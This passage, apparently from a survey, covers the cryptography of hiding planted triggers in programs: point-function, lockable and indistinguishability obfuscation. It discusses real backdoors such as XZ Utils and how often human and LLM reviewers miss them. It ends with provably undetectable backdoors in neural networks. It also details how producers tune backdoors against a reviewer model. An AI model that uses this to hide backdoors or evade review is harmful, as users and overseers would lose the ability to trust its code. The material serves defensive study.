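*Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (Canetti, 1997) illustrates the problem with a newspaper puzzle. Alice wants to print a puzzle along with a short string that lets readers check their answers. The string should help them no more than phoning an editor who answers only "right" or "wrong".

Printing f(x), where x is the answer and f is a one-way function, is not good enough. One-wayness only stops readers from recovering the whole answer, and f might still reveal half of its bits. If x were a 128-bit trigger, that would cut the search from 2¹²⁸ strings to 2⁶⁴. No fixed function can hide everything about x anyway, because f(x) is itself a fact about x. Canetti therefore added randomness. Alice picks a random number r and prints two numbers:

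a = r² mod p

b = a^h(x) mod p

Here p is a large prime for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime, and h is a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. To test a guess y, a reader checks whether a^h(y) mod p equals b. For example, with p = 23 and h(x) = 7, r = 5 gives the pair (2, 13), while r = 7 gives (3, 2). Canetti showed that, under strong versions of the Diffie-Hellman assumption, the pair only lets readers test guesses, as long as no single answer is too likely.

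A function that outputs 1 on a single string and 0 on all others is called a point function, and a program that stores Canetti's pair is an obfuscated program for one. Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, built another from a one-way permutation π, which is a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. The obfuscator picks 3n random strings τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on, and stores them along with 3n check bits:

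⟨x, τ₁⟩, ⟨π(x), τ₂⟩, ⟨π(π(x)), τ₃⟩, …

The bit ⟨u, v⟩ is 1 if the number of positions where u and v both have a 1 is odd. The program recomputes these bits from its input and opens if they all match the stored bits. A 128-bit secret uses 384 check bits, and the stored data takes up about 6 kilobytes.

Replacing the 384 check bits with coin flips gives a program that almost certainly refuses every input, because the chance that any input matches is at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, by the same counting as for the dead branch. Wee proved that for any efficient reviewer who gives a yes-or-no verdict, only polynomially many secrets x produce a program that the reviewer can tell from the coin-flip version with a noticeable advantage. A producer who draws x at random will almost never pick one of those secrets, so the reviewer can read the whole program and still not know whether it accepts any input.

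Wee's proof relies on the very strong assumption that efficient algorithms can invert π hardly any better than by guessing. A similar assumption is unavoidable, because Wee also showed that these obfuscators cannot exist if some algorithm solves circuit satisfiability noticeably faster than exhaustive search. The October 2026 algorithm for kSAT formulas does not give such a speedup for circuits with many more gates than inputs, because converting a circuit into a kSAT formula adds about one variable per gate.

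### Programs that open on a computed value

In 2017, two teams independently showed how to hide a much larger class of programs under LWE: Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, and Goyal, Koppula and Waters, in *Lockable Obfuscation*. The programs have this form:

```
locked(x):
    if P(x) = α:   return the message
    otherwise:     refuse
```

P can be any efficient program, and α is a secret value called the lock. Security requires an efficient simulator that, given only the sizes of P and the message, outputs a dummy program. If the producer draws α at random, independently of P and the message, the obfuscated program must be computationally indistinguishable from this dummy.

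It follows that nobody can efficiently tell a locked program that opens on some input from one that rejects every input. Let P₁ return its input unchanged, so that the locked program opens on α. Let P₂, padded to the same size, return all zeros on every input. If the lock α is a random 128-bit string, the program built from P₂ rejects every input unless α is all zeros. No efficient test can distinguish either obfuscated program from the same dummy, so none can distinguish them from each other.

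A program can have many different triggers. In one of Wichs and Zirdelis's applications, P decrypts its input with a secret key, so any encryption of α works as a trigger. A producer could make a new one for every use. A reviewer still could not tell whether the program had any triggers, even though it would have an astronomical number of them.

Wichs and Zirdelis ask why anyone would want a program that works correctly on inputs nobody can find, and answer that some users may know more about the lock than others. With planted behavior, the producer is the user who knows more.

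Both constructions rely on a sum that comes to zero only for the lock. For each bit of P's output, the obfuscator draws two random matrices, one to use if the bit is 0 and one to use if it is 1. It then adjusts one matrix so that the ones selected by the lock add up to zero. Here is a toy version with the lock 101, using numbers modulo 97 in place of matrices:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
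| If the bit is 0 | 20 | 71 | 25 |
| If the bit is 1 | 58 | 33 | 65 |

The output 101 selects 58 + 71 + 65 = 194, which is twice 97, so the remainder is 0. The other seven outputs leave remainders between 19 and 78.

A reader could find the lock in the toy example by trying all eight combinations, but the real program contains only encoded pieces of P. A user multiplies the pieces that match the bits of x and obtains each selected matrix multiplied by a secret, plus small errors. The sum of these results is close to zero when P(x) = α and otherwise looks random. Under LWE, a reader can learn nothing about P from the encoded pieces. The adjusted matrix also looks random if the lock is unpredictable enough, so a reader cannot tell whether any selection adds up to zero.

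This method directly handles only programs with a simple step-by-step structure. To lock an arbitrary P, the obfuscator encrypts P with fully homomorphic encryption and publishes the ciphertext. The user runs the encrypted P on x, and a small locked program decrypts the output and compares it with α.

Goyal and colleagues point out that their proof assumes only that LWE resists polynomial-time attacks. General iO proofs go through the inputs one by one, so they lose more security as inputs get longer. This proof avoids that loss by relying on the hidden lock instead.

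The toy example also shows how a dishonest producer might misuse the obfuscator's randomness. If the obfuscator had drawn 6 instead of 25, the output 110 would select 58 + 33 + 6 = 97, and the program would open on a second value. This would almost never happen to an honest producer by accident, but a dishonest one could search for such a draw. In *On Perfect Correctness in (Lockable) Obfuscation* (2020), Goyal, Koppula and colleagues considered an auditor who demands the original program and the random choices, then repeats the obfuscation to check that the result matches. This audit fails if a clean original and carefully chosen randomness can produce a program with an extra trigger. They therefore designed a version that never makes such errors and is still secure under the LWE assumption. The auditor would still have to judge whether the original is clean.

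Locked programs are of limited use to a producer who wants to tamper with the access routine. A locked program refuses nearly every input, but the access routine has to admit the staff. The producer could add a locked program to the readable routine as a separate branch, but the reviewer would see the branch and could delete it. The producer has to obfuscate the whole routine to make the branch blend in.

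### Erasing the branch with iO

Take the live and dead versions of the routine and a clean version without the branch, all padded to the same size. Two short steps show that no efficient reviewer can tell the live version from the clean one after iO:

1. The live and dead versions differ only in how the producer chose h. If a test could tell their obfuscations apart, anyone could use it to recognize outputs of G: put the string in question in place of h, obfuscate the routine and run the test. This would contradict the assumption that G is a pseudorandom generator.
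2. The dead and clean versions almost certainly compute the same function, so iO makes them indistinguishable.

In readable code, a reviewer could tell the dead version from the clean one at a glance. Obfuscation removes that difference.

This argument depends on the special properties of G. *On Extractability Obfuscation* (Boyle, Chung and Pass, 2014) proved a more general theorem. Suppose two programs differ on at most polynomially many inputs, and an efficient reviewer can tell their iO obfuscations apart with a noticeable advantage. Then an efficient algorithm given both programs in readable form can find an input on which they differ. So if those inputs are hard to find even with the readable programs, iO hides the difference, although its definition covers only equivalent programs.

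### From a detector to the trigger

The proof is simplest when there is only one trigger. Let C₀ be the clean routine and C₁ the planted one, and suppose they differ only on the string s. Treat the 128-bit strings as numbers from 0 to 2¹²⁸ − 1, and define a mixed program for each threshold t:

```
M_t(x):
    if x < t:    return C1(x)
    otherwise:   return C0(x)
```

The two routines differ only on s. If t is at most s, M_t follows the clean routine on s and computes the same function as C₀. If t is greater than s, M_t follows the planted routine on s and computes the same function as C₁. If all three programs are padded to the same size, iO makes the obfuscated M_t indistinguishable from the obfuscated C₀ in the first case and from the obfuscated C₁ in the second.

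Now suppose a reviewer has a test that flags 55 percent of obfuscated planted routines and 45 percent of obfuscated clean ones, an advantage of 10 percentage points. On fresh obfuscations of M_t, the test has to flag about 45 percent if t is at most s and about 55 percent if t is greater. Any other rate would mean that the test could distinguish two programs that compute the same function, which iO rules out. The rate therefore reveals on which side of t the trigger lies, and a binary search can find it. With 4-bit strings and the trigger 11, the search goes like this:

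| Threshold t | Share flagged | Where the trigger can be |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 45% | 8 to 15 |
| 12 | about 55% | 8 to 11 |
| 10 | about 45% | 10 or 11 |
| 11 | about 45% | 11 |

A 128-bit trigger takes 128 steps. At each step, the searcher obfuscates M_t about 2,000 times, runs the test on every copy and checks whether it flags more than half of them. By a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality, the result points the wrong way with probability at most

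e^(−2 × 2,000 × 0.05²) = e⁻¹⁰,

or about 1 in 22,000. The chance of an error anywhere in the 128 steps is below 0.6 percent. About 256,000 runs of the test would therefore find a string that no feasible amount of guessing would. If the test had an advantage of only 1 point, the search would need 100 times as many runs, which is still feasible.

Anyone who can detect a planted trigger in an obfuscated routine can also find the trigger, given readable copies of the routine with and without it. If the planted line is "if f(x) = h" and f is a one-way permutation, finding the trigger means inverting f at h. No efficient algorithm can do that, so no efficient test can detect the planted trigger. A real reviewer could not use this method of finding the trigger to catch a producer, because they would not have the readable planted routine.

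Obfuscation therefore makes deciding whether a trigger exists roughly as hard as finding it. This is not true of readable code, where the binary search does not work because a test's result could depend on the text of M_t in any way.

The producer can hide the planted line without writing the one-way function into the program. For a one-way permutation f, the conditions "x = s" and "f(x) = f(s)" hold for exactly the same input, so two routines that use them compute the same function, and iO hides which one the producer wrote. If the producer draws s at random and adds enough padding, iO therefore hides the planted line even when it contains the secret string in full.

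### When there are many triggers

With several triggers, a mixed program can contain some of them and not others, so it may match neither the clean nor the planted routine. As t increases, the share of programs that the test flags changes only when t passes a trigger. With d triggers and a test advantage of ε, at least one of these changes is ε/d or larger. For example, with 100 triggers and a 10-point advantage, at least one trigger changes the share by 0.1 points or more. Detecting a 0.1-point change takes about 10,000 times as many runs per threshold as detecting a 10-point change.

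Boyle and colleagues therefore search every interval across which the rate changes noticeably. Each such interval must contain a trigger, because otherwise the programs at its two ends would compute the same function. The search therefore follows at most polynomially many intervals, and at least one leads to a trigger.

This method fails if there are more than polynomially many triggers. With 2⁶⁴ triggers, each could account for as little as 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of the advantage, which is far too little to measure. Boyle and colleagues left open whether iO hides differences on that many inputs. Locked programs can have that many triggers and still be secure under LWE, but only because they have a special form.

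Differing-inputs obfuscation (diO), which Barak and colleagues proposed alongside iO, does not limit the number of triggers. Suppose an efficient procedure generates two programs, C₀ and C₁, and some auxiliary information. If no efficient algorithm given all three has more than a negligible chance of finding an input on which the programs differ, diO requires their obfuscated versions to be computationally indistinguishable, even to someone who has the auxiliary information. Programs that compute the same function have no such input, so diO implies iO.

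A producer could use diO to hide a branch that runs whenever the input is a message carrying the producer's digital signature. There are far more than polynomially many signed messages, but nobody can produce one without the signing key.

### Why general diO probably does not exist

In 2014, Garg, Gentry and colleagues, in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, used a branch of this kind to argue against diO. Their argument involves three programs:

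```
C0(m, sig):   return 0

C1(m, sig):   if sig is a valid signature on m:   return 1
              otherwise:                          return 0

B(C):         m = hash of C
              sig = signature on m, made with the secret key
              return C(m, sig)
```

Finding an input on which C₀ and C₁ differ requires forging a signature. The auxiliary information is an obfuscated program B that takes another program as input. Someone who receives an obfuscated C₀ or C₁ can feed it to B, which runs it on a validly signed message and returns 0 for C₀ and 1 for C₁. This works against every obfuscator, as long as B accepts programs as large as the obfuscator's output. As in the proof that VBB obfuscation is impossible, the attacker runs one program on another without understanding either.

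This contradicts diO only if the obfuscated B does not help anyone forge a signature. Garg and colleagues proved that running B does not help. Each run reveals one bit about the signature on one message. To learn another bit, the attacker must submit a different program, which has a different hash, so the new bit is about the signature on a different message.

They could not prove the same for someone who has B's obfuscated code, so they conjectured that some obfuscator hides the signing key well enough. If they are right, diO for all programs with arbitrary auxiliary information does not exist. They preferred the conjecture to diO because it would be easy to refute. Anyone who could extract a signature from an obfuscated B could show it, and they knew of no such attack. A supposed attack on diO is harder to check directly, because one would also have to prove that the differing inputs are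 hard to find.

Bellare, Stepanovs and Waters (2016), in *New Negative Results on Differing-Inputs Obfuscation*, used more standard assumptions in place of the conjecture to prove that diO for Turing machines does not exist. They assumed that one-way functions and iO for circuits both exist with subexponential security. Now that iO rests on well-studied problems, the result is stronger evidence against diO than it was in 2016. The result does not apply if the machines have a fixed limit on input length, or if the auxiliary information is shorter than the programs.

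As with the VBB theorem, a particular producer can avoid the attack, here by not supplying B. Garg and colleagues think it may still be reasonable to assume that diO holds for specific programs with specific auxiliary information. Their counterexample does not affect the theorem about polynomially many triggers, because C₀ and C₁ differ on every validly signed message.

### Where the guarantee stops

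In all these results, the reviewer compares one obfuscated program with another. The results do not show that a program with a planted trigger can pass for ordinary readable code, and with today's general-purpose iO, its size alone would reveal that it was obfuscated. A reviewer can avoid the problem by refusing all obfuscated programs, but may accept them because honest companies also use obfuscation to protect trade secrets.

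The trigger also has to be hard to find. If the planted branch runs only when the input is a particular date of birth, a reviewer could quickly try all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century, however well the producer had obfuscated the program.

An older version of the routine or a leaked note from the producer can also help a reviewer. The theorem of Boyle and colleagues accounts for this by giving the same information to the algorithm that searches for the trigger. For polynomially many triggers, the information therefore helps a reviewer detect a trigger's presence only if it would also help someone with the readable programs find a trigger.

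Using a trigger can expose it. If the login system records each string it admits and a reviewer compares the record with the staff list, the first unauthorized login reveals the secret string. The reviewer can then prove that the routine violates its specification by running it on that string, without understanding the obfuscated code.

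## Rejecting code that cannot be read

The simplest answer to obfuscation is to reject any program that looks obfuscated. Like a type checker, a reviewer who does this only has to be right about the programs they accept, so Rice's theorem and NP-completeness don't rule out this approach. The reviewer doesn't need a reliable way to recognize obfuscation, because they can reject any program with a part whose purpose they don't understand. This will exclude obfuscated programs along with all other unclear ones.

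Rejecting unreadable code burdens honest authors. Someone who wrote a fast but cryptic routine has to rewrite it, and a company that obfuscates its code to protect a trade secret has to reveal the secret or lose the customer. How much this matters depends on how many harmless programs break the rules and how easily their authors can fix them.

### Rules that a tool can check

People disagree about what is readable, and a persuasive producer can exploit that. Mechanical rules leave less room for argument.

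One option is to restrict the language. It can leave out features that let a program assemble text as it runs and then execute it, since the code that runs would otherwise not be the code the reviewer read. It can also leave out constructions that are easy to misread. In 2003, an intruder added this line to a copy of the Linux kernel's source:

```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
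```

The line made the current user number 0, the administrator, whenever a program passed an unusual pair of options. It looks like a check of whether the user is already the administrator, but the C language uses "=" to assign and "==" to compare, and the line uses "=". Nothing in it is obfuscated. A language that forbids assignments inside conditions would have rejected it.

A reviewer can also require every long constant to come from a public recipe. The eight starting values of the hash function SHA-256, for example, come from the square roots of the first eight primes. This rule deals with the constant h in the live-or-dead branch, because a recipe unrelated to the generator G will almost never produce one of G's outputs. The chance is at most 2⁻¹²⁸ per recipe, so a dishonest producer who tried 2⁶⁰ recipes would have only about a 2⁻⁶⁸ chance of finding one that worked. The rule must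 also limit the total amount of unexplained data, because a producer could avoid long constants by splitting h into eight 32-bit numbers and scattering them through the code.

Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006, would have failed this test because it used two unexplained constants. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict the generator's output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

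A canonical formatter lays out code in one standard way before anyone reads it, which exposes invisible characters and lines pushed off the edge of the screen. It can also strip comments and descriptions, which may bias AI reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites several experiments in which author names, change descriptions or earlier verdicts swayed a model's judgment of the code, though another found no significant effect from misleading comments. In one of the experiments, separating the code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

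Small modules with declared permissions limit what a reviewer has to read and what planted behavior can do. A compression routine, for example, should only take in bytes and return bytes, so it has no reason to open a network connection. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes a library of such modules. Several parties would review each module, verify its origin and test it in a sandbox before certifying it, and a public log would record every signature.

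The most thorough rule is to discard the producer's code and have someone else write the program again from the specification. If the second author never sees the original, a random 128-bit trigger cannot carry over to the new program, whether or not the original was readable. But the specification has to be complete enough, the second author has to be trustworthy, and rewriting a program has traditionally cost about as much as writing it the first time. A reviewer could instead ask for a formal proof, which moves most of the work back to the producer.

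### Opaque parts of honest software

Applied strictly, these rules would reject a lot of software that people rely on. Encryption code contains tables of numbers that look random. A library that reads images or compressed files needs damaged files for testing. Heavily optimized code sometimes contains constants that nobody can easily justify. For example, the video game Quake III computed inverse square roots using the constant 0x5f3759df, which had no explanation in the code. A trained neural network may consist of billions of unexplained constants.

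Authors can make some of these parts checkable by providing a way to regenerate them. The substitution table in the AES encryption standard follows from a short formula, so a reviewer can recompute it. A reviewer can also recompile a program from source and compare the result with the delivered file, if the build process gives the same output every time. A script can often generate test files. This doesn't work for photographs, recordings or measurements, which can't be regenerated.

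Rejecting unreadable code is particularly difficult for web software. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei et al., 2026) describes a harmless package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, that a model flagged as malicious because it contained a block of encoded code. In June 2026, attackers used a similar technique in ai-sdk-ollama, a package with over 100,000 weekly downloads. They stored their program as a list of 1,338,787 integers, which the package decoded and ran. A ban on encoded code would have stopped the attack, but it would also have rejected the harmless package.

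Exempting test data is risky too. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils, a compression library. In 2024, an attacker who had gained its maintainer's trust hid malicious code in its test files. Reviewers had little reason to question these files, since a compression library needs corrupt archives for testing. Altered build scripts extracted the code and linked it into the library, where it could give the attacker control of machines that accept remote logins.

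Text files can serve the same purpose. In *Shape-Shifting Malicious Code in Software Backdoors via Language Models*, Ebrahimi Fard, Weissberg and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking READMEs, contributor guides, Bash scripts and Perl scripts from which a short routine can recover a hidden program. The hidden programs came from five real backdoors, including the one in XZ Utils, and two standard attack programs.

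In their user study, presented at the AsiaCCS security conference, participants saw three files at a time, two real and one doctored, and tried to pick the one that didn't belong. The 28 people in the final analysis all had a background in computer science. They chose the doctored file 40 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. They did best on contributor guides, where they were right up to 67 percent of the time, partly because the doctored guides were unusually long.

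Automated detection was also weak. The best detector of AI-written text caught 31 percent of the doctored code files at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A classifier trained on the attack's own output caught 94.8 percent when people had written the harmless files, but none when AI had written them. This weakness will matter more as AI writes more documentation.

Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues conclude that projects should vet their contributors and keep records of who changed what. That is sensible, but a reviewer who can set rules could also forbid running anything computed from data. A doctored file does nothing until some code decodes it and runs the result. The decoder can take too many forms for a search for known patterns to work, but the rule covers all of them. However, ordinary build scripts constantly break this rule because they generate code, unpack archives and call other programs,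 so many projects would have to replace their build systems to comply.

### How often reviewers find planted code

Readability rules only help if reviewers notice problems in the code they can read, and the evidence on human reviewers is discouraging. *SeRe* (2026) cites a finding that only 1 percent of review comments on Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, addressed security. Another study found that reviewers often missed two of the most common flaws in web software. Across 3,126 open-source projects, those with more thorough review tended to have fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers made little difference. These studies mostly concern accidental flaws rather than deliberately hidden ones.

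Language models are good at detecting short malicious programs and worse at detecting long ones. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested three inexpensive models on 4,884 npm files, half of them malicious. Each model read a file once and rated how malicious it was.

| Model | Malicious files missed | Missed among files over 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7.2% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 34.9% |
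| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.5% | 34.3% |

The overall false alarm rate was 0.5 percent or less. About 30 percent of the large files were too long for the models to read, and the researchers counted these as if the models had judged them harmless. The models missed 16 to 21 percent of the large malicious files when a tool first decoded and shortened the files, then sent only the most suspicious parts of any that were still too long. Most of the researchers work for Socket, which sells this kind of scanning.

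Recognizing that a program is malicious is easier than explaining why. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, most of them small or old by late 2026. They graded the models by F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.99 at telling malicious packages from safe ones, but the sample included only 10 malicious packages. On a larger set of 370, they averaged 0.69 at naming the general kind of malicious behavior and 0.48 at identifying the specific signs of it. They did worse on longer packages, although half of the malicious ones had 36 lines or fewer. Malware like this often attacks as soon as someone installs it, so it is easier to spot than an extra condition in a login routine.

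Models have more trouble with compiled programs, which lack most of the names and structure that make source code readable. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to four open-source network programs and gave AI agents the compiled files and reverse-engineering tools. In most tasks, the agent had to identify the function containing the backdoor. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49 percent of the time, even though the researchers had made little effort to disguise the backdoors. Models reported nonexistent problems in clean files 28 percent of the time.

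In one case, the researchers added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command it received in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact place where the program ran the command but classified it as probably a normal feature, without checking where the command came from. A rule that requires an explanation for every command a program runs would have forced that check.

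Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, which publishes this benchmark's results, lists one model that found 46 percent of the backdoors with no false alarms and another that found 49 percent with a 17 percent false alarm rate. The second would be nearly useless for screening. If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, then out of 100,000 programs it would correctly flag 49 and wrongly flag about 17,000, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real. The newest models listed date from early 2026, and later ones probably do better.

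Hidden behavior is easier to find when a program can be compared with an earlier version. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 flagged the compromised XZ library from summaries of how the compiled code had changed. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged the library harmless from its own summaries but flagged it when given GPT-5's. The attack had been public since March 2024, so both models may have learned about it in training.

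Automated testing can also use an earlier version of the program. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, run the new version on many generated inputs for ten minutes and record which services it requests from the operating system. Their tool raises an alarm if the new version makes a combination of requests that is unusual for it and that the old version does not make on the same input. Across 13 programs, the tool caught 90 percent of backdoored code changes and 83 percent of backdoored full releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2 percent of runs on harmless changes and 4.3 percent of runs on harmless releases.

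The backdoors in that test had triggers that a guided search can find, such as a username containing ":)". The search would almost certainly miss a 128-bit string checked through a one-way function. This is a good reason to combine testing with a rule against unexplained constants, which removes the conditions that testing cannot get past and gives it a better chance of reaching the remaining code.

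Even accurate detectors can produce more false alarms than people have time to review. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (2025). PyPI's maintainers said they could spend about 20 minutes a week on false alarms. A newer detector limited to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent stays within that time, but it catches only 43 percent of malicious packages.

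### Why finding accidents is different

AI has been much more impressive at finding flaws that nobody planted. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had used its Claude models to find and report 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of these vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94.2 percent as real. This partly answers an objection in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that outsiders could not judge such results without knowing the false-alarm rate. However, the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the models' 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reported vulnerabilities to maintainers without this check. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the confirmed share also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix.

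A reviewer cannot use these numbers to estimate how likely a planted trigger is to escape detection, because they count only what the models found, and nobody knows how much the models missed. When researchers do know which flaws are there, they can see that models can miss most of them. In *AgentLens* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 searched for 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In three attempts on its own, it found none, two and two. A more structured audit found 15.

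Accidental flaws are also easier to confirm. Most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic has published in detail are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't. A suitable input makes the program crash or sets off an automatic check, so the model can check whether the flaw is real without knowing what the program is for. The planted line in the access routine never causes a crash. It does what its author intended, and the model can tell that it is wrong only by comparing it with the specification.

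The most important difference from accidental bugs is that a producer can adapt a planted flaw to the reviewer. A producer with access to the reviewer's model, or a similar one, can test many drafts against it and submit only one that passes. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 percent of planted flaws and each draft has an independent chance of escaping. After 60 drafts, the producer has about a 95 percent chance of finding one that the reviewer misses. Benchmarks whose backdoors were written without this kind of selection therefore overstate how well a reviewer would do against a determined producer.

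Skill at finding accidental bugs still helps against one kind of concealment. A producer may plant a flaw that looks like an ordinary memory error, because they can call it a mistake if anyone notices. A reviewer who finds and fixes memory errors removes this flaw too, without needing to know whether it was deliberate.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Readability rules also depend on someone having time to read the code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and one engineer supervising Claude completed the work in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer, with support from a team, drove most of that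 work.

A person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 33 working weeks to read a program of 535,000 lines, and 50 weeks for one of 800,000. An AI reviewer reads much faster, but Noirot Ferrand and colleagues put the usual limit on what a model can read at once at 200,000 to a million tokens. At ten tokens a line, the smaller program has more than five million. The reviewer therefore has to read it in pieces, and could miss planted behavior that is spread across several of them. Small modules with narrow permissions help because they limit how the pieces can interact.

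Cheap rewriting also makes some of the rules more affordable. GitHub's engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At that price, an organization could have its most sensitive programs written a second time from their specifications. Translating the existing code directly would not serve the same purpose, because a faithful translation would include the planted line. Using the same AI model to write both versions would also be unwise, since a model that planted something once might do it again.

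Rejecting harmless code also causes less delay when an AI can rewrite it in minutes, so a reviewer can set stricter rules than human programmers would tolerate. But a dishonest producer can resubmit just as quickly, and every rejection that comes with reasons shows them what to change. It is therefore safer to give detailed feedback only on mechanical rules, such as those about constants and formatting. If the reviewer finds planted behavior in a program that passes those rules, they should investigate the producer instead of asking for another draft.

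## Undetectable backdoors in trained neural networks

A reviewer can reject source code that nobody understands, but the same rule would exclude every neural network, because nobody can say what most of a network's weights are for, even when the trainer was honest. The remaining options are to run the network on chosen inputs and to analyze its weights. Since 2022, theorists have proved that, for several kinds of network, neither method reliably reveals a well-made backdoor.

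### What "undetectable" means

In most of these results, the trigger is a secret way of altering any input rather than a single secret string. In the bank example, the dishonest supplier can change a few low-order digits in any loan application so that the model approves it, and could sell this as a service. Goldwasser and colleagues, who give this example, define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first replaces honest training and produces a tampered model and a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input into a nearby one that the model classifies differently.

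Honest training uses random numbers, so it produces a distribution of models. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish tampered models from honestly trained ones by running them, and white-box undetectable if none can do so even when given all the weights. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so a model with either kind of backdoor must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one.

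Both definitions depend on what counts as honest training. A backdoor that is undetectable among networks trained in an unusual way could be obvious among ordinary ones. The definitions also don't require that the key let its owner do anything other people can't.

### A signature check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction works for any classifier. The supplier adds a component that reads one part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature on it. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's output. In a loan application, the signature could be hidden in low-order digits that would not normally affect the decision.

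Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the tampered and original models differ, even with all the weights. Seeing other people's signed applications does not help anyone sign a new one, a property called non-replicability. The construction needs only one-way functions.

Like the planted line that used a one-way function, this hides the trigger but not the component that checks for it. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the component from a reviewer who has the weights. They showed that some lattice-based signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so adding one would not make a large network deeper.

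They also proved that a backdoor can survive further training. Any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes its weights. A reviewer who tried to train the network would notice that the weights stayed the same, which would be a warning sign.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a method called Random Fourier Features. It produces a network with one hidden layer, which computes

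h(x) = sign of the sum of wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The notation ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying gᵢ and x entry by entry and adding the results.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn, plus some number of full turns, which reverses its sign. Here is an example with three features:

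| Output weight | Turns before | Cosine before | Turns after adding s | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 2.60 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −0.20 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 2.35 | −0.59 |

The weighted sum changes from about −0.40 to 0.40, so the classification flips. The same s works for every input, whatever output weights training produced.

The tampered vectors look like ordinary Gaussian noise except along the direction of s, where they bunch together at regular intervals. Distinguishing them from real noise is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. An efficient solution would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. These problems use plain lattices, so the November 2026 algorithm for structured lattices does not apply. A reviewer with the training data, the training code, the weights and even the random numbers still cannot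 efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting such a direction is called sparse PCA, and researchers believe it is hard when the extra variation is small enough.

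These results limit what anyone can certify about a model from its weights. Suppose a training method, used honestly, always produced networks that no small change to an input could fool, but a malicious trainer could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor. An efficient checker that never approved a backdoored network would then have to reject almost every honestly trained one too, unless it had evidence beyond the weights.

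Anyone who sees both an original input and its altered version can use the random-features backdoor from then on, because the key is the offset added to the original. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) add in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that repeated use could leave the same offset in a system's input logs.

The researchers built the backdoor with ordinary scientific Python libraries. On inputs of 64 numbers, the tampered model was 68.8 percent accurate and a clean one 68.4 percent. The real key changed 86.9 percent of the model's answers, while a random fake key changed 48.9 percent, about the rate expected by chance. After the researchers adjusted one parameter, the real key changed at least 99.8 percent of answers. Six statistical tests, some on the weights and some on the model's behavior, showed no significant difference between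 tampered and clean models.

This shows that the mechanism works and requires no special cryptographic software. It is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable at this size, because Collins and colleagues used general tests, such as whether the weights follow a normal distribution, and did not try a detector designed to find the secret direction. They tested inputs of at most 128 numbers and caution that nobody has shown the underlying problem to be hard at that scale.

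### Making every honest model unreadable

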